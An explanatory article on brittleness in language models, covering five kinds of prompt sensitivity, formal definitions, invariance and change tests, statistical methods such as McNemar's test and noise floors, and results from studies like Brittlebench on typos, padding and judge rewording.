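# Five kinds of brittleness in language models: lexical, structural, semantic, contextual and world-model failures

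## What brittleness is and where the five kinds come from

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that replies to a piece of writing (the prompt) with more writing. Brittleness is a large change in the model's answers, or in its accuracy, after a small change to the prompt or to the situation the prompt describes. It matters for testing because people rarely phrase a question the way a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) does, and a score on one fixed wording doesn't show how much the score depends on that wording.

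Take an ordinary question about a bus:

> The number 12 bus leaves Mill Street at 8:10 and reaches the hospital at 8:35. Anna has to be at the hospital by 8:45. If she catches this bus, will she be on time? (A) Yes (B) No (C) Impossible to tell

The right answer is yes. An item is a test question together with its right answer. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an item, and a variant is the altered item. Here are five variants, one for each kind of brittleness.

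| Kind | Change to the bus question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "reaches the hospital" becomes "gets to the hosptial" | Stays yes |
| Structural | The three options appear in reverse order | Stays yes, though its letter moves from A to C |
| Semantic | The question becomes "will she avoid being late?" | Stays yes |
| Contextual | A new sentence: "The hospital café serves soup on Tuesdays." | Stays yes |
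| World-model | A new sentence: "Roadworks add twenty minutes to the journey today." | Changes to no, since the bus now arrives at 8:55 |

A model that answers the original correctly but answers no to any of the first four variants is brittle in the everyday sense. In the roadworks variant, a brittle model still answers yes.

Brittleness is different from plain inability. A model that cannot compare two clock times will do badly on both the original question and its variants, and that shows up in an ordinary accuracy score. In their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) also distinguish between models that plainly fail a task and models that look adequate on it but turn out to be unstable. They call the second a robustness issue.

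Larger models still have the problem. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on perturbed versions of popular benchmarks, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading commercial models of 2025. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change, such as a typo or stray spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 6.5 points and GPT-5's by about 9.3. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so it might well do better at full effort.

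### Nguyen's list

The five names come from a textbook. Nguyen (2025), in *AI in Action*, an online reference that teaches the subject through mathematics and Python code, sets them out in a chapter on language models. His definitions, slightly reworded, are these:

- Lexical brittleness is sensitivity to synonyms, small changes of wording or changes of format, such as a bulleted list in place of a paragraph.
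- Structural brittleness is sensitivity to the order of parts that are logically independent of each other, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or the worked examples in a prompt.
- Semantic brittleness is failure under a logically equivalent paraphrase, for instance a negated question with the polarity of the answer adjusted to match, or the same policy stance in different rhetoric.
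- Contextual brittleness is sensitivity to additions that seem irrelevant, such as an unrelated sentence or a different stated demographic for the user.
- State or world-model brittleness belongs to models that behave consistently on situations exactly like their training data and "fail catastrophically" when a small change alters the underlying environment. His example is a navigation task in which a few roads close.

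Nguyen also advises that a good evaluation should try to measure all five kinds. He presents the list as an aid for people who build and measure things. He reports no experiment that arrives at these five, and the sample test program that follows the list covers only paraphrase and negation. The list is a useful checklist but not an established standard, and other researchers classify brittleness differently. Romanou and colleagues sort their perturbations into four groups, and Song and colleagues put order effects, framing effects and distracting information together under cognitive biases.

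### The definition in symbols

Nguyen also gives a formal definition, for tasks where the model picks from a fixed set of answers. Let $x$ be an input, here the text of the bus question. Write $f(x)$ for the answer the model gives and $y(x)$ for the true answer. $T$ is a set of allowed changes, all of them meant to preserve meaning, and $t(x)$ is the input after one such change $t$. The model is brittle on $x$ if $T$ contains some $t$ for which

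$$y(t(x)) = y(x) \quad \text{but} \quad f(t(x)) \neq f(x).$$

In words, the true answer is the same before and after the change, and the model's answer is different.

If an item has only one true answer, two different answers cannot both be right, so every brittle item involves at least one error. The model may get the variant wrong, the original wrong, or both wrong in different ways. Romanou and colleagues record only whether each answer is correct, so a switch from one wrong answer to another, which counts as brittleness under Nguyen's formula, does not show up in their figures. A single change that alters the answer makes an item brittle, so adding changes to $T$ can never reduce the number of brittle items found. A model that answers yes to everything is not brittle under this definition, which is a reason not to rely on the definition alone.

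A test can easily break the condition on the true answer by accident. Nguyen's sample program includes what he calls a toy example, a routine that replaces "should" with "should not" in a policy question and keeps the old label. But someone who supports a ban on cars would agree that the city should ban them and disagree that it should not, so the test would label a model brittle for handling both statements properly. Romanou and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which a change preserves meaning if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information the question needs. A language model checked samples of their variants against this criterion, human experts labelled some of the riskier ones, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

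The definition so far is all or nothing. Nguyen's graded version looks at how far the model's probabilities move, whether or not the answer changes:

$$\mathrm{Brittle}(x) = \max_{t \in T} \; \lVert p_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x)) - p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \rVert_1.$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers for input $x$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The double bars with the small 1 denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists' probabilities for each answer. It ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when no answer has a nonzero probability in both. The "max" selects the allowed change that produces the largest distance.

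Suppose the model gives the original bus question 0.80 for yes, 0.15 for no and 0.05 for impossible to tell. With the typo, the probabilities become 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The distance is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.50, but yes is still the most likely answer, so this is not brittleness under the all-or-nothing definition. With the soup sentence, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The distance is now 0.70 and the answer has flipped to no. If $T$ holds only these two changes, the model's brittleness on the item is 0.70. The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction, because a model balanced at 0.51 against 0.49 will flip when the probabilities move by a total of 0.04.

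### Invariance tests and change tests

Nguyen's formula fits four of his five kinds of brittleness, but not world-model brittleness. The formula requires the true answer to stay the same, and the roadworks change it, because Anna will now be late. A closed road in his navigation example also changes the answer if the correct route ran along it. Under the formula, a model that sticks to the old answer therefore counts as no worse than one that finds the new answer.

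The fix is to add a second type of test. Software engineers have long used metamorphic testing, in which they run a program on two related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be, without needing to know the correct output for either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language software in a method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer, so the model's answer shouldn't change either. In a directional expectation test, the tester expects the output to respond in a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make a program rate the tweet's mood as more positive.

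In a change test, which is stricter, the perturbation alters the correct answer and the tester knows what the new answer should be. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of this too. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are the same question, but they become different questions if Turkey replaces England in one of them.

They compared the two types on the task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates, using BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the time that are tiny by present standards. Changing a person's name in both questions should not affect the verdict, and the models failed this invariance test 11.8% and 9.4% of the time. Changing the name in only one question should make the pair non-duplicates, and the failure rates were 35.1% and 30.1%. Current models' failure rates can't be inferred from these figures, but it is still true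 that a model that ignored names altogether would pass every test of the first type and could fail every test of the second. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) covers both types for in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

Fixing one fault may make the other worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied deliberate attacks on classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to a category. Defences that kept a classifier's answer steady under small, meaningless changes made it less accurate on small changes that did alter the true category. The researchers also built changes that provably did not alter the best-defended classifiers' answers, although human labellers judged that the category had changed. Their work does not settle whether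 training a chat model for steadiness has the same drawback, but it does make a high score on invariance tests alone hard to interpret.

### Sorting a case

The kind of brittleness a test probes depends on what the tester changes. It is lexical if the change is to the words or the format, structural if it is to the order of the parts, semantic if it is to how the proposition is expressed, and contextual if it is to the surrounding material. Changing the situation itself tests for world-model brittleness.

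The rule is about meaning, and the form of an edit can be misleading. The soup sentence and the roadworks sentence each add one line, but only the roadworks affect when the bus arrives. Similarly, a user's stated age is surrounding material in a question about a timetable but part of the situation in a question about a drug dose. Ribeiro and colleagues pair "Does Anna love Benjamin?" with "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which changes the order of the names. This is still a restatement and belongs with the semantic cases, because the parts of a sentence are not independent items in a list.

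Lexical and semantic brittleness are the hardest two of the five kinds to tell apart. Replacing a single word with a synonym is clearly a lexical change and rewording the whole sentence is clearly a semantic one, but many changes fall in between, and two careful testers could classify the same variant differently.

The rule depends on what changed in the item, whether or not the right answer changes too. If the roadworks add five minutes instead of twenty, the bus arrives at 8:40 and Anna is still on time. This still changes the situation, so it is a world-model case, even though the tester would run it as an invariance test. Test sets should include some cases like this, because otherwise a model could score well by answering no whenever the word "roadworks" appears.

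The rule sorts changes and leaves causes open: one weakness inside a model might well produce failures of several kinds.

### The older sense of the word

AI researchers called programs brittle long before language models existed. In the 1980s they applied the word to expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, used it for systems that were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that usually could not detect their own limits. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. Lenat, Prakash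 and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed brittleness on the lack of general knowledge behind the rules. Under one of their example rules, a patient has a symptom if the patient answers yes when the doctor asks about it. The rule fails when someone lies or misunderstands the question, and a programmer then has to add the exception by hand. They proposed giving the program an enormous store of common-sense facts from which it could work out such exceptions itself. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, gave the example of an imaginary skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

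A spotted car is very different from anything the builders of a skin-disease program had planned for. The present sense of brittleness differs in that it includes failures on inputs close to ones the model handles, such as the bus question with a typo, which is almost identical to the question the model has just answered correctly. World-model brittleness is the closest of the five to the old meaning, because a road closure puts a model that has learned a city's usual routes in a situation its training did not cover.

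## How a brittleness test is built and scored

To test a model for brittleness, a researcher takes a set of items like the bus question, makes variants of them, gives the model both versions and compares the results item by item. Before comparing them, the researcher needs to check that the expected answer to each variant is correct and that the scoring program reads the model's answers correctly. A mistake in either can make a model look brittle when it isn't.

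### Items, variants and answers

Most researchers take their items from existing benchmarks, which come with correct answers. The test works better if the model can answer most of the items correctly. If the model is only guessing, any edit may change its answer, and the test then measures lack of ability more than brittleness.

Simple programs add the typos and stray spaces and reorder the options. Paraphrases often come from another language model, and a person may have to write variants such as the roadworks sentence. The researcher chooses how heavily to perturb the text, and this affects the result. The typo program that Romanou and colleagues used picks each word with a probability of one half, which produces many more typos than most people make. A drop in accuracy from typos means little unless the researcher also reports how many typos there were.

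The next step is to check that the variants keep the question's meaning. Romanou and colleagues report a 99.8% success rate on 2,400 variants, each with one of the four word-level changes most likely to do damage: typos, split words, merged words and deleted stopwords (short common words such as "of" and "to"). GPT-5 judged that five variants had lost something the question needed, typically because the edit had broken up a phrase like "greater than" or removed the small word that related two quantities. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human experts' labels 94% of the time.

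One faulty template can distort a whole study's results. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how consistently language models grade other models' work. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which did not pass review, one instruction template reversed the meaning of the answers. As a result, a model that graded consistently appeared to contradict itself, and measured disagreement rose for every model tested.

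A change test needs a new answer key as well, with "no" for the roadworks variant.

Then the model answers both versions under the same settings, and a program marks the replies. Marking can be difficult even for yes/no questions. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, and its marking program could not classify 3.2% to 8.7% of the replies. These included hedges such as "possibly", refusals, and replies that strayed from the question. The researchers excluded them, which may hide brittleness if the rewording made the model hedge, but counting every hedge as an error could exaggerate it.

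### What to count

Suppose a model answers 100 items in their original wording and again with one perturbation, with these made-up results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 70 | 10 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 10 |

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the variants, in percentage points. Here it is zero, because the model gets 80 items right both times. The flip rate is the share of items where the model's answer changes, which here is at least 20%. If the model also switched from one wrong option to another on four of the ten items it got wrong both times, the flip rate is 24%. A researcher who records only whether each answer is right or wrong will still measure 20%.

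Worst-case accuracy is the share of items the model gets right under every version tried, here 70%. The spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy across versions, here zero again. Some researchers report the standard deviation of the accuracies instead of the spread.

Spread can also be larger than the accuracy drop, because some harmless edits raise accuracy. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 1.9 points, while putting spaces around it raised accuracy by about 1.5, a spread of about 3.3 points.

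In practice, too, overall accuracy can stay level while results on individual items change. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on function calling, where the model must pick the right software function and fill in its inputs. Each request was wrapped in four harmless ways, such as adding neutral labels around it. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 80% and 82% every time. Yet the reported paired differences imply that two of the wrappings gave different results on roughly 3% to 4% of attempts, several times the typical change in accuracy.

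Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare when there are several variants per item. Like Nguyen's formula, *PSF-Med* counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. If each paraphrase independently flips 5% of items, four paraphrases give a flip rate of about 18.5%. Adding variants can also lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. Researchers can instead report how often two versions of an item get different answers, a rate that does not rise just because there are more versions.

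In a change test the model should flip its answer, so a high flip rate is good if the new answers are right. The natural score is the share of items the model gets right in both versions.

### McNemar's test

An accuracy drop of a few points may be luck. Because both scores come from the same items, the researcher should check by comparing the results item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much this helps when comparing two models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If the researcher treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the models typically have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to one model on two versions of a test.

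McNemar's test is the standard method for paired results that are either right or wrong. Let $b$ be the number of items the model gets right in the original and wrong in the variant, and $c$ the number where the reverse happens. The usual form, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) sets out, is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Items with the same mark both times are left out of the formula because they carry no information about a difference. Suppose in another set of 100 items, 18 go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right. The accuracy drop is 14 points and $\chi^2$ is $13^2/22$, or about 7.7. If the perturbation were equally likely to hurt or help, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so this drop is probably real.

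When few items change outcome, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which two methods tackle the same 20 problems. The new method solves 8 problems that the old one failed and fails 1 that the old one solved. If each of these nine problems were a fair coin toss, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1, in either direction, would be 20 in 512, or 3.9%.

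McNemar's test only shows whether the changes go mostly in one direction. In the first table, ten items got worse and ten got better, so the test correctly detects no drop in accuracy, even though a fifth of the items changed.

In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small language model on 3,380 benchmark items, then ran it again with the model's working memory stored at lower numerical precision to save space. Compared with one of the original runs, 63 items became right and 61 became wrong, and McNemar's test found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.93). The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy alone would not have shown that 124 results changed. Whether 124 is a lot depends on how many results change between runs with identical settings.

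### The noise floor

The noise floor is the flip rate when a researcher reruns the identical prompt. Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes from earlier studies that replies can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word.

One reason is rounding. A server handles many requests together, and the tiny rounding errors in one request's arithmetic depend on the others in the batch. Occasionally an error changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply changes too. In Rane's example, the correct answer to a word problem is 26. After a change of server settings that should have had no effect, the reply matched the original for nearly half its length, then added one word to a sentence and ended with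 an answer of 13.

Rane measured the floor by restarting the same system, and again by sending the same requests in a different order:

| Share of items with a difference in | After a restart | After reordering the requests |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of the reply | 24.6% | 29.0% |
| The final answer | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| The mark (right or wrong) | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The lower-precision memory changed 3.4% of the marks, about twice the noise floor, so it had an effect of its own. The table also shows that a noise floor has to use the same measure as the flip rate it is compared with. For example, a perturbation that changes the wording of 25% of the replies has had no more effect than a restart.

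One rerun isn't enough to establish the floor. Rane restarted the system twice after the first run, and the three pairs of runs differed on 25 to 62 items. When Rane used the pair with the fewest differences as the floor, an unchanged system failed Rane's own pass-or-fail rule, so Rane recommends at least three runs. The floor also depends on the task, and long mathematical derivations flipped most often because each extra step is another chance for a word to change. These results come from one researcher and one model with 4 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to large commercial models.

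Chen and colleagues ran their 150 function-calling items ten times at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the items changed their mark at least once. Their main conclusion is that harmless rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. But this compares how much individual items vary under rewording with how much the average over all 150 items varies under rerunning, which is bound to be much smaller. Their appendix also gives the rerun variation for individual items. Compared with that, the variation across the four wordings is about 4.4 times as large for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.7 times as large for Gemini, and about the same for Llama 3.3 70B.

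Subtracting the floor from the flip rate can make a very noisy model look less sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose a model always answers yes to one wording of a question and always no to another. Its answers differ between wordings 100% of the time and never differ between reruns of the same wording, so the difference is 100 points. A noisier model might answer yes 70% of the time to the first wording and 30% of the time to the second. Its answers differ between wordings 58% of the time and between reruns 42% of the time, so the difference is only 16 points, even though the new wording also reverses its usual answer. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't draw conclusions about a model on a task where its reruns agree less than 90% of the time.

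### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, the work of Romanou and colleagues at Meta and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, first appeared in March 2026 and came out in revised form that October. Its 15 perturbations fall into four groups:

- word-level changes, such as typos, split words and deleted stopwords
- padding, meaning a string of quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt
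- added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote

The researchers used six multiple-choice benchmarks, one benchmark of programming problems and one of school mathematics. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Smaller checks on three other model families gave broadly similar patterns. For each group of changes, they report the drop in score under the most damaging change. This makes the figures somewhat pessimistic, particularly for the word-level group, which has six changes while the others have three each.

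They also looked at rankings, since people mostly use benchmarks to decide which model is better. They ranked the six open-weight models on each task, applied one perturbation and ranked them again. The order changed in 63% of cases.

That number sounds worse than it is, because the order of six models changes as soon as two neighbours trade places, and some neighbours were close to begin with. Two of the Llama models averaged 64.7% and 66.4% on the unperturbed questions. The rank correlation is more informative. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, and for six models it is 0.94 when one neighbouring pair swaps. In prompts without worked examples, it averaged 0.91 after extra spaces around punctuation, or about one or two swaps, and 0.63 after padding with line breaks. At 0.63, a ranking isn't much use for choosing between models of similar strength. Romanou and colleagues ran each version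 only once, so some of the swaps may be noise.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from some items being harder than others and how much from the prompt. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right under version $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

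$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first part measures how much the average mark varies between items, and the second measures how much the marks vary within a single item. The brittleness share is the second part divided by the total. For a model's overall share, each part is added up over all the benchmarks before the division.

Two items under four variants are enough to show the arithmetic:

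| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Average | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight marks are 1, so the overall average is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two item averages, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from the overall average, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the average of the variances within each item, 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.1875. The brittleness share is the prompt part divided by the total variance, which is two thirds.

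The brittleness share is easy to misread because it depends on the total variance. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 items right and gets the other two right half the time. Its accuracy is 99%, and hardly anyone would call it brittle. But the total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the two unstable items contribute 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 of it, so the brittleness share is about one half. Suppose a second model always gets 40 items right, always gets 40 wrong and gets the other 20 right half the time. It is unstable on ten times as many items, but its brittleness share is only 20%. Any report of the share should therefore include the accuracy and the flip rate.

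The published share of variance within items is roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than about a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It is over half on MMLU (broad exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), while item difficulty accounts for most of the variance on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues think MMLU and GPQA have become saturated, meaning that many models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in how wording affects their answers, as in the 98-out-of-100 case. For the weaker models on GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. If a model guesses at every item, all the items are equally hard for it and nearly all of the variance is within items.

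Since each version ran only once, the prompt part also includes any variation a rerun would have produced. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their prompt share an upper bound. Rane's results allow a rough estimate of this variation. Noise adds variance equal to half the rate at which two runs disagree, so a noise floor of 1.7% adds about 0.009. For a model with 86% accuracy, as in Rane's study, the total variance is about 0.12, and noise would make up about 7% of it. If the models in Brittlebench are about as noisy as Rane's, rerun noise explains only a small part of a brittleness share of one half. GPT-5 and Claude run on servers that outside researchers don't control, and their noise could be larger.

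### Whether the scoring is to blame

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the brittleness reported in the literature comes from crude scoring. For multiple-choice questions, a common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and ignores what it writes. For open questions, a program often looks for a fixed pattern or matching words. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model worded it, and a new prompt template may well change the wording.

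One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each item. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. The researchers scored each reply twice, once with the usual rules and once with an LLM judge, a language model that sees the question, the right answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

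The LLM judge also made model rankings more consistent. For four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The increase was smaller on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, from 0.15 to 0.50. On a mathematics benchmark, the judge made almost no difference because the rules could already recognise equivalent formulas.

This is strong evidence that bad marking can create huge swings in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the answers themselves are stable. The best evidence on that point is in their own paper. To check the LLM judge, human annotators marked the replies of one model to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The share of questions on which all 12 replies got the same mark was:

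| Benchmark | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six together | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures to mean that the template hardly matters. But on more than a quarter of the questions, changing the template changed whether the model was right at least once, and no marking program was involved. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of only 0.005, yet 7 of the 50 questions changed their mark under some template. The gains and losses cancel in the average, as in the table of 100 items above.

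The 73% is a strict measure, since one odd result out of 12 counts against a question. Gemma-2 is also a fairly small model and was probably guessing at many of the GPQA Diamond questions. Even so, the objection counts against large swings in accuracy under crude marking, not against flips in general. It also doesn't cover typos, because none of the 12 templates had any.

Some of the largest drops in Brittlebench look like marking problems. The model has to put the letter of its answer inside a tag, and a program reads only the tag. When the prompt included worked examples and had quotation marks around it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Guessing would score between 20% and 25% on questions with four or five options. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form. Someone whose software reads the tag would still call that brittle, but it is a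 different failure from choosing the wrong option. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both stayed far above chance under every perturbation.

### Brittle judges

An LLM judge's verdicts may change with the wording of its own instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 human-labelled items. Depending on the item, a judge decided whether a statement was true, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, or picked the more relevant of two passages or the better of two replies. It saw each item four times, twice under one set of instructions and twice under a paraphrase. The researchers measured the effect of rewording by how much less often a judge agreed with itself across the two wordings than within the same wording.

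| Task | Average cost of rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 18.1 |
| Truth of a statement | 5.7 |
| Better of two replies | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a drop of less than 2 points as too small to matter. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and after adjusting for this, the researchers could show a drop of more than 2 points only for coherence and truth. Much of the coherence drop comes from the five-point scale, on which a judge can easily move from a 3 to a 4. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points.

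They present this partly as an answer to Hua and colleagues, because replacing rigid rules with a judge doesn't help much if the judge is brittle as well. The answer is only partial, since none of the four tasks gives the judge an answer key, and comparing a reply with a known answer is surely easier than rating coherence. Hua and colleagues did try a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results, but they did not reword the judge's instructions. Neither study measures how much rewording the instructions changes the verdicts of a judge that has an answer key.

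If the judge in a brittleness test gets the same instructions for the original items and the variants, its sensitivity to those instructions can't cause flips by itself. Its run-to-run noise still can, so a measurement of the noise floor should rerun the judge along with the model. JudgeSense included no OpenAI models among its 25 judges, and nobody independently confirmed that the instructions in each of its 40 pairs ask for the same judgement. Some of the measured sensitivity could therefore come from real differences in meaning.

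## Lexical brittleness in spelling, word choice and formatting

Tests for lexical brittleness change a prompt's words or format. Some add character noise, such as typos and stray spaces. Others replace words with synonyms, or change the separators between options, the capitalization, the padding around the prompt, or the choice between bullets and prose. In the bus question, misspelling "hospital" as "hosptial" is character noise, replacing "leaves" with "departs" is a synonym change, and replacing "(A)" with "a)" is a formatting change. These are all invariance tests because the right answer is still yes.

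### How a typo reaches the model

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser produces them by cutting the text into words and word fragments from a fixed list. A common word such as "hospital" is usually a single token. The list has no entry for "hosptial", so the tokeniser might cut it into "hos", "pt" and "ial". The model then receives three odd pieces instead of one familiar word, and every later token moves two places along. Models work out what each token means from the tokens before it, so one misspelling can affect everything that follows.

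In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which typos lengthened a word problem from 48 tokens to 63. The model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number it had copied from the question.

The way a tokeniser splits text can greatly affect a model's performance. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, added extra characters after every character of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open-weight model, solved only 3.2% of the problems with one letter A after each character, but did better with two. The tokeniser had been merging single As with neighbouring letters, and the anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced every character to be its own token.

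### Typos and stray spaces

Models differ in which kind of character noise hurts them most. Romanou and colleagues measured these average accuracy drops, in percentage points, on their six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 |
| Runs of spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 5.49 |
| Merged words | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
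| Split words | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

After each character, the program had a one-in-ten chance of inserting up to ten spaces, which could split a word such as "hospital" into "hosp      ital". These spaces reduced Claude's accuracy more than typos did, while GPT-5 lost more accuracy from typos.

The damage was far worse on programming problems, where Llama 3.3 70B solved 47.6% of HumanEval from clean prompts and 1.8% after word-level changes. Models copied the noise into their code, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which cannot run even though the logic is right. These failures seem to reflect trouble correcting the spelling more than trouble programming.

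Zhu and colleagues used lighter noise, making one change in each of 10% of the words. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and a letter swap exchanges two adjacent letters. For comparison, they inserted filler such as "um" and "you know", which lengthens a prompt without misspelling anything.

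On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard noise and to 56.9% with letter swaps, but it still scored 84.0% with added filler. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the same model lost about 7 points from either kind of misspelling. With 30% of words altered, the four models averaged 19.1% on GSM8K under keyboard noise and 11.2% under letter swaps. Llama 3.3 70B held up better in a check on 100 problems, losing 1 point from keyboard noise at the 10% rate and 13 from swaps.

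Part of the drop in GSM8K accuracy probably comes from edits that change the correct answer. If a letter swap changes the arrival time in the bus question from 8:35 to 8:53, Anna is late. The old answer key then marks a model wrong for correctly answering "no".

Zhu and colleagues looked at 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean problem. When a swap changed a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it changed only words. Their explanation is that a number usually appears once and the model can't recover it from the surrounding text, whereas it can often guess a misspelt word. They also point out that a corrupted number is still a valid number, which they say makes repair difficult. It also means that an answer marked wrong may be correct for the changed problem. The 33% is therefore the fairer measure of brittleness, and it is still high. In Brittlebench,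 the typo program had to leave equations and mathematical expressions unchanged.

### Why misspellings do harm

Zhu and colleagues trace the harm to what they call attention diversion, in which the fragments that the tokeniser produces draw the model's attention. Attention is how a model weighs the other tokens in a prompt as it processes each one. When 30% of words had swapped letters, the corrupted tokens received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama 3.1 8B. Filler never received more than 2.5%.

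Diverted attention doesn't seem to cause the errors on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention was diverted less on GSM8K problems than on BoolQ questions, but accuracy fell far more. The researchers also tested four models on 100 misspelt GSM8K problems, replacing each model's attention pattern with the one from the clean version of the problem. This made all four models less accurate, significantly so in three, probably because they were attending to the right positions but the content there was still wrong. Restoring both the attention pattern and the content recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. The result for the fourth was too uncertain to interpret.

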